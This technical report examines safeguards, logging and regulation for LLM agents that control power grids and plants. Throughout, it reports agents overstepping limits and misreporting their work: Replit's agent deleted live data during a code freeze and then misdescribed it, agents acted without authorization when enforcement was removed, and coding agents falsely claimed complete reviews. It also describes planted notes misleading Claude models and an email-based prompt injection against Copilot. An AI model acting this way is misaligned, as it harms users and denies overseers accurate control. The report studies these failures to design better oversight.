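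The true share of unsafe requests that the independent check approves could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 7.3%. None of the unsafe requests it approved would have taken the voltage above 1.055. Attacks adapted to the check raised that share to about 20%, even after Xia fixed a weakness they had exposed.

The 22% rejection rate for safe requests is high partly because Xia deliberately chose requests near the limit. Without the partial trial, the check rejected 56% of safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but 1% of those that ended at least 0.75% below it. An operator could therefore use it only for requests near the limit. This would also save time, since requesting a meter reading takes minutes.

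When the check reads more meters, it approves fewer unsafe requests but rejects more safe ones. Going from one meter to 16 cut approvals of unsafe requests from 19% to 0.2%. Rejections of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter is another chance for an error to push the sum over the limit. When Xia reduced the meters' lasting error from 0.5% to 0.1%, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 4.0% to 1.4% and rejections of safe requests fell from 36% to 9%.

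Xia compared checking the four readings directly with feeding them into the estimator, tuning both methods to reject safe requests equally often. The direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests, and the estimator approved 32%. The estimator blends the readings with the false data, so they typically removed only 16% of the false shift. In the example above, the estimate would rise from 1.031 to 1.0326. Adding 0.015 gives 1.0476, so the filter would still approve the request.

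Giving all the solar systems' data very little weight reduced the estimator's figure to 10%, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust. When only one company's data were false, that estimator did better than the direct check because it could still use the rest of the data.

### When the records are wrong

Meter readings helped less when the records contained mistakes. Electricity reaches a feeder on three wires, called phases, and many small solar systems connect to only one. If the records list the wrong phase for a solar system, the simulation adds that system's voltage rise to the wrong wire.

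With this mistake in the records, the ordinary filter approved 42% of unsafe requests. Adding meter readings cut this to 28%, and adding the partial trial as well cut it to 12%. The meters' phase labels come from the same records, so an accurate meter can still lead the software to check the wrong wire. The trial more than halved the failures here because it tests how the real grid responds, though it made almost no difference against false data.

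Large mistakes were easier to catch. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the measurements conflicted so strongly that the ordinary filter approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the record.

### Claude models that checked without being told to

Xia also let three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on requests. They could run the estimate and the simulation, read up to 12 meters, and test a change by making up to half of it. In the first set of trials, the models had no filter and no instructions to verify anything.

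Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary filter had, because they had the same estimate. Instead, they read meters in 89–100% of the trials. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or passed it to a person. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data pushed the voltage over the limit. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved all 174.

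Because of this caution, the models allowed only 68–76% of the extra power when the data were accurate and the request was safe. The trusting script combined with the independent check allowed 96% in the same cases.

The models were also easier to mislead than a fixed rule. Xia added a note, supposedly from a company that manages solar systems, saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Opus approved none. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar systems and none where the simulation predicted the largest rise.

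Wrong phase labels caused more trouble. Of 23 unsafe requests, four ended in a violation with Haiku, one with Sonnet and none with Opus. Writing the checking procedure into the prompt changed the counts to one, four and two, but the sample is too small to show whether this helped. The written procedure was cruder than the filter's statistical tests, and a script that followed it exactly let six of the 23 requests through.

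Across the trials without written instructions, the models' decisions caused eight violations. The independent check would have prevented seven of them.

### Voluntary and mandatory checks

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent checker as a tool. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the mandatory version, it accepted an approval only if it came with a token that the checker had issued for exactly those export caps. Xia also ran a script that never used the checker.

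| Decision-maker | Used the checker when voluntary | Violations when voluntary | Violations when mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of trials | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% of trials | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never checks | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. In all but one case, the checker had verified the approval that caused the violation, usually because a phase label was wrong. In the remaining case, the checker's own partial trial briefly took the voltage 0.01% over the limit. When the check was voluntary, the agents approved 23 requests without a matching token, but none caused a violation.

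Requiring a check can prevent only the failures caused by skipping it. The requirement prevented all 72 of the script's failures, but the script never obtained a token and so could not release any power. For the agents, the requirement reduced the safe power released by two to five percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for protection in case a future model, or an agent given a more persuasive note, skips the check.

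Agents in other settings have been less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of the runs with skipped files, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. In another study it cites, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible, as false voltage readings normally do.

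Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested rules enforced by software outside the model on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The enforcement software allows only listed tools, limits the number of steps and requires an operator's approval for actions with side effects. It also copies every number in an answer directly from the engineering software's results. These rules held in all 1,416 runs with four models. When the researchers removed the enforcement software, the model they tested carried out the action without authorization in all 45 runs that required approval.

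The Greek system ensures that each number the operator sees came from the engineering software, but it can't ensure that the number is accurate. If a sensor reports a false voltage, the operator will see that voltage with the correct unit, time and source.

### A second check or independent evidence

In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to add a second checker when the first is unreliable. Their agents proposed software operations, such as restarting a job or changing access rights, and two AI checks had to approve each one. The data were often out of date. The first check always used a source with the same origin as the agent's data, and the researchers varied the second check's model and source.

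| Unsafe proposals that passed both checks | Second check uses the same source | Second check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74% | 33% |
| Different model | 63% | 23% |

Changing only the data source reduced unsafe approvals by 41 percentage points, compared with 11 points for changing only the model. But when every source was out of date, 41% of unsafe proposals passed even with a different model and a different source, because a second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong.

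The checker must also be able to interpret the evidence. In a test with financial documents, the independent source gave no benefit, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the small size of the models they used as checkers.

Showing the agent better evidence did not remove the need for enforcement either. Zheng and colleagues gave agents one chance to revise 192 unsafe proposals. After the agents saw data from the independent source, 70% of the proposals were still unsafe, compared with 92% when the new data came from the same source as the old data.

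Different models can also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to their data source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. If the agent is a strong model, a strong checker's errors may therefore be more similar to the agent's than a weak checker's would be.

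The problem is older than language models. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without discussing it with each other. Each version was very reliable on its own, but over a million tests, several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In some tests, eight failed together. These shared failures occurred because the students had found the same parts of the task difficult.

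Extra checkers can make matters worse if people count their agreement as new evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that adding more AI reports from a single source produces severe overconfidence when the method for combining them assumes they are independent.

An engineer can find out how much independent evidence a plant has by tracing every check back to its sensors. If the agent, the filter and the approval screen all use the same thermometer, one wrong reading can lead to a common-cause failure, and adding a second filter or a second operator with the same screen would not help. Zheng and colleagues recommend labeling every tool result with the origin of its data, so that software can count checks with a common origin as one.

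## Two production outages involving AI agents, and what event logs can show

When a wrong command gets past every check, somebody has to find out what happened. The agent's own explanation is often the quickest source, but it can be wrong about what the agent did, why it did it and whether the damage is permanent. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted data that a customer's live app depended on. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. Both incidents happened in software infrastructure rather than in plants, but the agents could act directly on live systems, as an agent that writes setpoints can.

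### Replit: data deleted during a code freeze

Replit's agent builds apps from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. On the ninth day of the project, he discovered that the agent had deleted the live data.

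The agent had the permissions to do this because Replit at the time used the same database for previews, testing and production (the live app), as Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports. SaaStr says its team never imagined that the test and live databases were the same.

The approval requirement existed only in the conversation. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. No software enforced these instructions, and SaaStr says Replit's design made a real freeze impossible. This is why staff at the Advanced Photon Source don't rely on prompt instructions for safety.

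The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, according to Fortune (2025). TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation. That lack of access could explain the false answer without any attempt to deceive.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's documentation as of December 2026, the agent cannot modify the production database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only copy. These restrictions protect the data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

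The agent can still affect live data indirectly. It can change the structure of the test database, for example by deleting a column, and Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes a new version. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the user renames a column but doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in it are lost. The last safeguard is therefore the user's review of the warning, which has the same weaknesses as other human review.

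### Amazon: an outage with a disputed cause

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on the AWS outage, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes its account. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that the system ran on. The outage lasted 13 hours.

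Amazon accepts that an interruption occurred but disputes its importance and cause. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The Standard reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the event was "brief", but Amazon's statement omits how long it lasted and how engineers restored the service.

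Amazon attributes the outage to "user error," specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to the *Financial Times*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions.

Amazon says that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action. The *Financial Times* reports that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper has publicly established whether Kiro requested authorization in this case or, if it did, whether the engineer saw that the request involved a deletion. An execution log that included the approval requests could show both.

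Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. The permissions matter more for prevention, because an engineer can restrict them without predicting what an agent will choose. But to estimate how often such outages will happen, Amazon also needs to know how often the agent chooses a destructive solution when a person would not. Amazon has said it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

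After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the remaining dispute is partly about which division it belonged to.

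### Industrial accidents

A limited search on 6 December 2026 (one news query and one web query) found no documented industrial accident caused by an LLM agent. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022. The kinds of incident Mawson names include deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls, but no plant accidents.

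The search did find an injury involving older automation. In 2019, somebody changed an automated guided vehicle's software to let it enter a previously off-limits area. The vehicle put down a pallet of tiles there and pinned a worker against another pallet, fracturing her hip. A coworker tried the emergency stop, but it failed, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*. An LLM agent with permission to edit restricted areas could make the same change.

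A search this small could easily have missed an accident, and incident databases also have gaps. MIT's overview of AI incidents, for example, draws on the AI Incident Database, which depends on reports from experts and the public. Outsiders probably won't hear about a reactor that briefly overheated, though they can see when a website is down.

### What the Replit agent got wrong about its own actions

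Lemkin asked the Replit agent what had happened, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes several of its answers. Some can be compared with other evidence:

| Agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It deleted live data during the freeze | Masad confirmed that the agent deleted data from the production database |
| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin restored them |
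| It destroyed "months of work" | Lemkin had been building the app for nine days |
| It "panicked" after database queries came back empty | None in the published accounts |

The statements sound equally certain, so a reader can't tell from the wording which are true. A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by generating words that fit the conversation. When a user asks an agent why it deleted a database without permission, an apology with a dramatic reason fits well, whether or not the reason is accurate.

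Lemkin later told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent's statement that it had deleted the database. He said he would have found out that the statement was wrong if he had challenged it, presumably because the data were recoverable. An investigator who relied on a false report of a setpoint change, like those from Joo and Kim's agents, would look for a fault in equipment that had never received a command.

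A database's own record of the commands it executed is better evidence, as is a plant controller's record of the setpoints it stored. The agent must not be able to edit these records. If a log is in a folder that the agent can clean up, the agent may delete it by mistake.

### A log entry for the reactor

Du and colleagues recommend logging every tool call with its arguments and the value it returned, in a form that people can search later. In a plant, the log also needs the checks and the equipment's response. In the invented reactor example, an entry for the request to raise the temperature could look like this:

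| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 4182, opened 14:05:10, closed 14:07:33 |
| Agent and model | Reactor agent 2.3, exact model version, high effort, instructions version 17 |
| Inputs | Reactor at 120.1 °C (sensor T-101, read 14:05:00); feed analysis (read 13:58:00); full text given to the model |
| Proposal | Reactor 1, raise setpoint from 120 °C to 124 °C; stated reason: "feed composition has changed" |
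| Filter result | Passed at 14:05:12 |
| Margin, permitted range | Maximum 130 °C, so 6 °C to spare |
| Margin, step size | Maximum 5 °C, so 1 °C to spare |
| Margin, simulation | Peak 127 °C, limit 172 °C, so 45 °C to spare |
| Approver | Operator 27, accepted without changes at 14:07:31 |
| Command sent | Write 124.0 to the reactor 1 setpoint at 14:07:32 |
| Equipment readback | Controller returned 124.0 at 14:07:33 |

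The agent needs its own identity. If it runs under an engineer's role, as reportedly happened at AWS, and the log records only the role, an investigator can't tell the agent's commands from the engineer's. The log should also record the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without changing its everyday name.

The logged inputs should include everything the model received, because the cause of an incident may lie there. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an incident broadly, as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. It mentions a case in which researchers put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal a user's sensitive information. A log without that email would contain the leak but not the reason for it.

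The log should also identify the equipment unambiguously, as another deletion shows. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as duplicates that were safe to remove, and deleted it. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. Logging the full name of each deleted resource would show that the live system had been deleted, which would not be apparent from an entry such as "delete the duplicates".

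Margins are more useful than a bare "passed" or "blocked". Rosenthal could trace most of the distillation filter's blocks to one badly placed limit because the log contained these details. Margins on accepted proposals can also give early warning. If the simulation margin shrinks from 45 °C to 20 °C over a month, engineers can investigate before the filter blocks anything.

Logs this detailed take up little storage space. An agent that makes a proposal every five minutes produces about 105,000 entries a year, which take up 2.1 gigabytes at 20 kilobytes each. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, but a slow fault such as corrosion may give engineers a reason to keep them longer.

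The software should log each command before sending it and add the readback afterwards. If the computer crashes in between, the operator will see an entry with no readback and know to check the controller. If the log is unavailable, the software should not send the command. All the computers need synchronized clocks. If the controller's clock is three minutes slow, its readback will appear to come before the operator's approval.

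### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Any edit to an execution log should leave a trace, because people sometimes have reasons to change a record after an incident. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages of its website and app. Nolan reports, citing CNBC, that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. This may have been ordinary editing of a draft. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not its cause.

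A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1).

In a toy version simple enough to check by hand, each entry contains one setpoint, and the entry's hash is the last three digits of 7 × the previous hash + the setpoint. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. Somebody later changes the second setpoint from 124 to 121.

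| Entry | Original setpoint | Original hash | Setpoint after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 124 | 964 | 121 | 961 |
| 3 | 122 | 870 | 122 | 849 |

If the forger changes only the setpoint, the stored hash of 964 no longer matches the entry. A more careful forger also recalculates every later hash. The altered log then passes all its own checks, and the only remaining sign of the change is the final hash, which is 849 instead of 870. An investigator can notice this only with a trusted copy of the original final hash.

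In the toy version, the forger could also change the third setpoint to 143, which brings the final hash back to 870. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement text with the same SHA-256 hash.

The plant has to keep the trusted copy somewhere the forger can't reach, such as a computer that another department controls, and update it often. If the software copies the latest hash once an hour, a forger can rewrite or delete up to an hour of recent entries without detection. A mismatch shows that the log has changed but doesn't recover the original text, so the plant also needs a backup of the log.

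A hash chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. In the trapped-ion laboratory, Wang and colleagues record every execution call and authorization decision in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Runs that bypass the safety filter may still be missing from it.

The chain also cannot reveal an entry that was false from the start. If a drifting sensor reads 120 °C when the reactor is at 126 °C, the chain will preserve the wrong reading unchanged. It will also preserve a setpoint change that the agent invented if the software logs the agent's report as though it were a command. To find these errors, an investigator has to compare the log with separate evidence, such as a second sensor or the controller's history.

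### Gaps in the recorded reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a log can include this text. It may contain a clue, such as a misread unit or a wrong assumption about a valve. But it is not a complete record of how the model reached its proposal, because the model can work out some steps without writing them down, and some providers give customers only a summary of the written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

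The stated reason in the reactor entry is that the feed composition has changed. But an old shift note that recommended 124 °C for a different product may have influenced the model instead. The written reasoning might not mention the note even if the note decided the outcome.

An engineer can test this by running the same model on the logged inputs with and without the note, repeating each version many times because model outputs vary. If the model proposes 124 °C in 48 of 50 runs with the note and in 3 of 50 without it, the note clearly affected the proposal, whatever reason the agent gave. This test requires the complete inputs and access to the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

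### Diagnosis, accountability, replay and live alarms

For diagnosis, engineers compare values that should agree. In the reactor example, different mismatches point to different faults:

| Evidence | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The log has 120 °C as an input, but a second sensor read 126 °C | Sensors |
| The operator changed the proposal to 122 °C, but the software sent 124 °C | Approval software |
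| The software sent 124 °C, but the controller returned 120 °C | Connection or controller |
| The agent reported a change, but neither the log nor the controller has one | Agent |
| The controller's setpoint changed, but the log has no command | A second route to the controller |

Accountability requires evidence of who had the authority to act and who used it. The entry shows that somebody accepted the change from operator 27's account. It should also let investigators identify the people who set the limits and granted the permissions. In the AWS outage, a log that named only the engineer at the keyboard would have left out whoever configured the role.

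Replay means running recorded events again, for example to test a new filter on last year's proposals. Software without an LLM should give the same decision every time if the log contains all of its inputs and the version of the code. An LLM may give a different decision, so replaying the whole system can show what the system tends to do but can't prove what it did on a particular day. Replay software should be connected to a simulation and have no route to the equipment, or an old command could reach the reactor a second time.

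These three uses can prevent a repeat of an incident, but only a live alarm can limit the damage while the incident is still happening. Software can compare log entries as they arrive and alert an operator when the readback differs from the command, or when the agent reports a change that the controller never received. Such an alarm could have exposed the false reports from Joo and Kim's agents within seconds.

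Whether an alarm helps depends on how fast the damage happens. Suppose a software error turns an approved setpoint of 124 °C into 142 °C, the reactor warms by 0.5 °C a minute from 120 °C, and the product spoils at 130 °C. An alarm one minute after the command leaves the operator 19 minutes to correct the setpoint. A database command can delete everything before anyone reads the alarm, so permissions, a filter or an approval step has to block it before it runs.

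## What governments require: the 2025 security guidance and European law

As of December 2026, few binding rules on AI applied to an LLM agent in a plant. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published voluntary guidance in December 2025, and the European Union's main duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027. Older safety standards already set out the evidence engineers need before they may rely on a protection, and that evidence would be hard to produce for an LLM agent's safety filter.

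### Voluntary guidance from seven countries

CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks. Because LLMs can invent plausible but false answers, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". For other uses of AI in OT, they recommend the following:

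- **Human decision points.** Operators should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. If AI changes control logic, a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state should trigger human intervention.
- **Safe operating limits.** Operators should define safe limits for each device and use them to detect when the AI's behaviour drifts.
- **A separate identity in the logs.** The AI's identity should differ from those of people and ordinary machines.
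- **False alarms.** Operators should know how many to expect and compare that number with how often real problems occur. When real problems are rare, most alarms can be false, as with the hypothetical filter described earlier.
- **Fallback to non-AI control.** Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant returns to conventional control. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

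The agencies place typical LLM use on business networks, away from the equipment. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection into it. This suits a model that analyses data or advises an operator, but an agent that writes setpoints needs some route into the plant. A designer could follow the spirit of the advice by having the agent leave its proposals in a queue outside the plant for the plant's own software to collect and check.

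The guidance creates no legal obligations. The agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required in critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT. They consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT.

The agencies include a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. It requires only that false alarms be rare and give staff enough context to act on them, so an operator who copied this example would not know how many false alarms are too many.

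### When industrial AI is high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Some fall on the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A plant that builds its own agent can be both.

Industrial AI can be high-risk because of its role in critical infrastructure or because it is part of a regulated product. For critical infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarises in McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*:

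1. The AI is a safety component.
2. It helps to run a water, gas, heating or electricity supply, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure.
3. The government has designated its operator as a critical entity.

An ordinary chemical factory does not meet the second condition. An agent there could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that needs an outside safety assessment.

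The definition of a safety component is therefore crucial. The European Parliament and Council changed it in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the new definition, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if its purpose is optimisation. The definition excludes AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation or convenience, with no bearing on safety.

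Suppose an LLM agent saves fuel at a district-heating plant by changing boiler setpoints. Its purpose is optimisation, but a bad setpoint might burst a boiler. The operator could argue that an independent trip system would prevent this, so a failure of the agent would not endanger anyone. Some of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support that argument:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
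|---|---|
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud-computing centre | Predicting the load on a data network |
| A pressure sensor for drinking-water pipes | Predicting gas-pipeline maintenance, with separate safety systems still working |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting electricity demand, with separate safety functions |

The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. It also lists detecting grid anomalies as not high-risk when an operator checks the anomalies and the AI only supports the operator's decision, but this is hard to distinguish from the last high-risk example in the table. None of the grid examples describes an agent that changes settings itself, the kind used in Xia's simulations of solar power.

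Splitting the work among several agents would probably not avoid the high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also cover linked AI systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the new definition took effect, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

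A safety filter looks like a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. However, a filter made only of fixed rules probably isn't an AI system under the Act, which defines one as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. In some plants, both the agent and the filter could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, the agent because it only optimises and the filter because it isn't AI.

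### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation applies | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties apply to high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
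| AI Act duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Matching AI requirements for machinery apply | By 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers may also keep selling new units of the same model if its design stays the same. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

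The exemption could be very useful for a conventional controller that runs unchanged for 20 years, but it may be less useful for an LLM agent. Osprey's developers, for example, replaced their entire planning software with a commercial coding agent. A European operator who did the same after the deadline could lose the exemption if the authorities considered the change significant.

### Logs, oversight and operators' duties

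Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Logs from those systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

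For an industrial agent, the provider has to decide which events to log. The reactor log described earlier included the margins, the approver and the controller's readback, none of which Article 12 mentions.

Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would be too short for some of the tests described earlier. A site that plants one known error a week needs about seven months to collect 30 results, and by then it could have deleted the first month's logs.

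Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so approval could be limited to selected actions. An operator who watches and can step in may be enough, since oversight measures should match the system's risks and autonomy.

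The last item on the list, a stop button, is harder to provide in a plant than in an office. An agent can stop within a second, but the reactor keeps running at the last setpoint the agent wrote. The button must therefore trigger a fallback that is safe in the reactor's current state.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and make sure any input data they control is relevant to its purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, employers must tell workers and their representatives.

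### The Machinery Regulation

Machines such as industrial robots and presses have their own EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before a manufacturer can sell it. Annex III of the regulation includes rules for control systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour:

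- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions. The retention period for these data is one year.

For control systems more generally, the annex also requires a log of interventions and of safety-software versions installed after the sale. This log must be kept for five years after each installation. Authorities can request both kinds of record to check that a machine complies. The Commission still has to amend this annex, so manufacturers should check the retention periods against the current text.

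The term "self-evolving" clearly fits a controller that keeps learning while it runs, but it is less clear whether the term fits an LLM whose parameters stay fixed. An agent can still change its behaviour without retraining. The agents at the Advanced Photon Source, for example, do this by storing corrections from operators. A manufacturer who sells an agent with this kind of memory should probably assume that the rules apply.

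The first rule resembles the permitted list and ranges in Joo and Kim's filter. It requires limits on what the machine may do but can't ensure that each action within them is sensible. A robot arm could stay within its movement space and still put the wrong part in a press.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally also going to apply directly to AI safety components in machines. To avoid overlapping rules, the July 2026 amendments moved machinery to a different part of the Act, where those duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on logging, human oversight and the provider's retention of logs. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

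The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory that buys a robot with high-risk AI will not have the AI Act's duties to appoint a competent overseer and keep the logs. General workplace-safety law still applies to the factory. The manufacturer will have to build in the means of oversight, but using them well will be up to the factory.

### How a protection earns credit

Engineers who design safety instrumented systems must estimate how often each protection will fail. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is the version for process plants such as refineries. Engineers give credit to a protection when they count on it in calculating a plant's risk. They can do this only if the protection has a stated failure probability, is independent and is tested regularly.

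**Failure probability.** For a protection that has to act no more than about once a year, engineers use the average probability that it fails when needed. The standards divide this probability into safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
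| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Process plants rarely use the fourth level, SIL 4. If a protection has to act more often than once a year, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

Protection must be independent of the event that creates the danger, so that the event cannot also disable it. If a broken thermometer causes the controller to overheat a reactor, an automatic shutdown that relies on the same thermometer does not count as protection against that event.

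**Testing.** A valve that has rusted open looks normal until somebody tries to close it. For a simple device with hidden faults,

average failure probability ≈ fault rate × time between tests ÷ 2.

If a valve develops such a fault once in 50 years on average and engineers test it every year, the result is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. If they test it every five years, the result is 0.05.

Suppose a safety filter catches 950 of 1,000 unsafe proposals in a benchmark. If it performed equally well in the plant, its failure probability would be 0.05. It would then reduce risk by a factor of 20, which is in the SIL 1 range. If the agent made one dangerous proposal a year, one would get through every 20 years on average.

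In the benchmark, however, the filter always had correct sensor readings. Suppose that in the plant, 80% of dangerous proposals are mistakes the agent makes with correct readings, and the other 20% result from a false reading that the filter also uses. The filter misses 5% of the first group and all of the second, so its failure probability is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.24.

A dangerous command would get through about every four years rather than every 20 years. The filter reduces risk by a factor of about four, which is below the minimum for SIL 1.

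Giving the filter its own sensor would help with the false readings, but the 5% figure would still come from a benchmark. Catching 29 out of 29 dangerous proposals would show with 95% confidence that the filter's failure probability is below 0.1, because a filter that missed 10% would pass that test less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Showing that the probability is below 0.01 would require catching 299 out of 299. Tests of this size are practical, but the cases have to be a random sample of the dangerous proposals that the plant will face. Nobody has such a sample before the agent starts work, and a new model may make different mistakes.

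IEC 61511 also allows a risk reduction factor of at most ten for a protection in the ordinary control system, unless engineers build the protection to the standard for safety systems. Engineers therefore could not claim a factor of 20 for a filter on the plant's ordinary control computer, even if the 5% figure were right.

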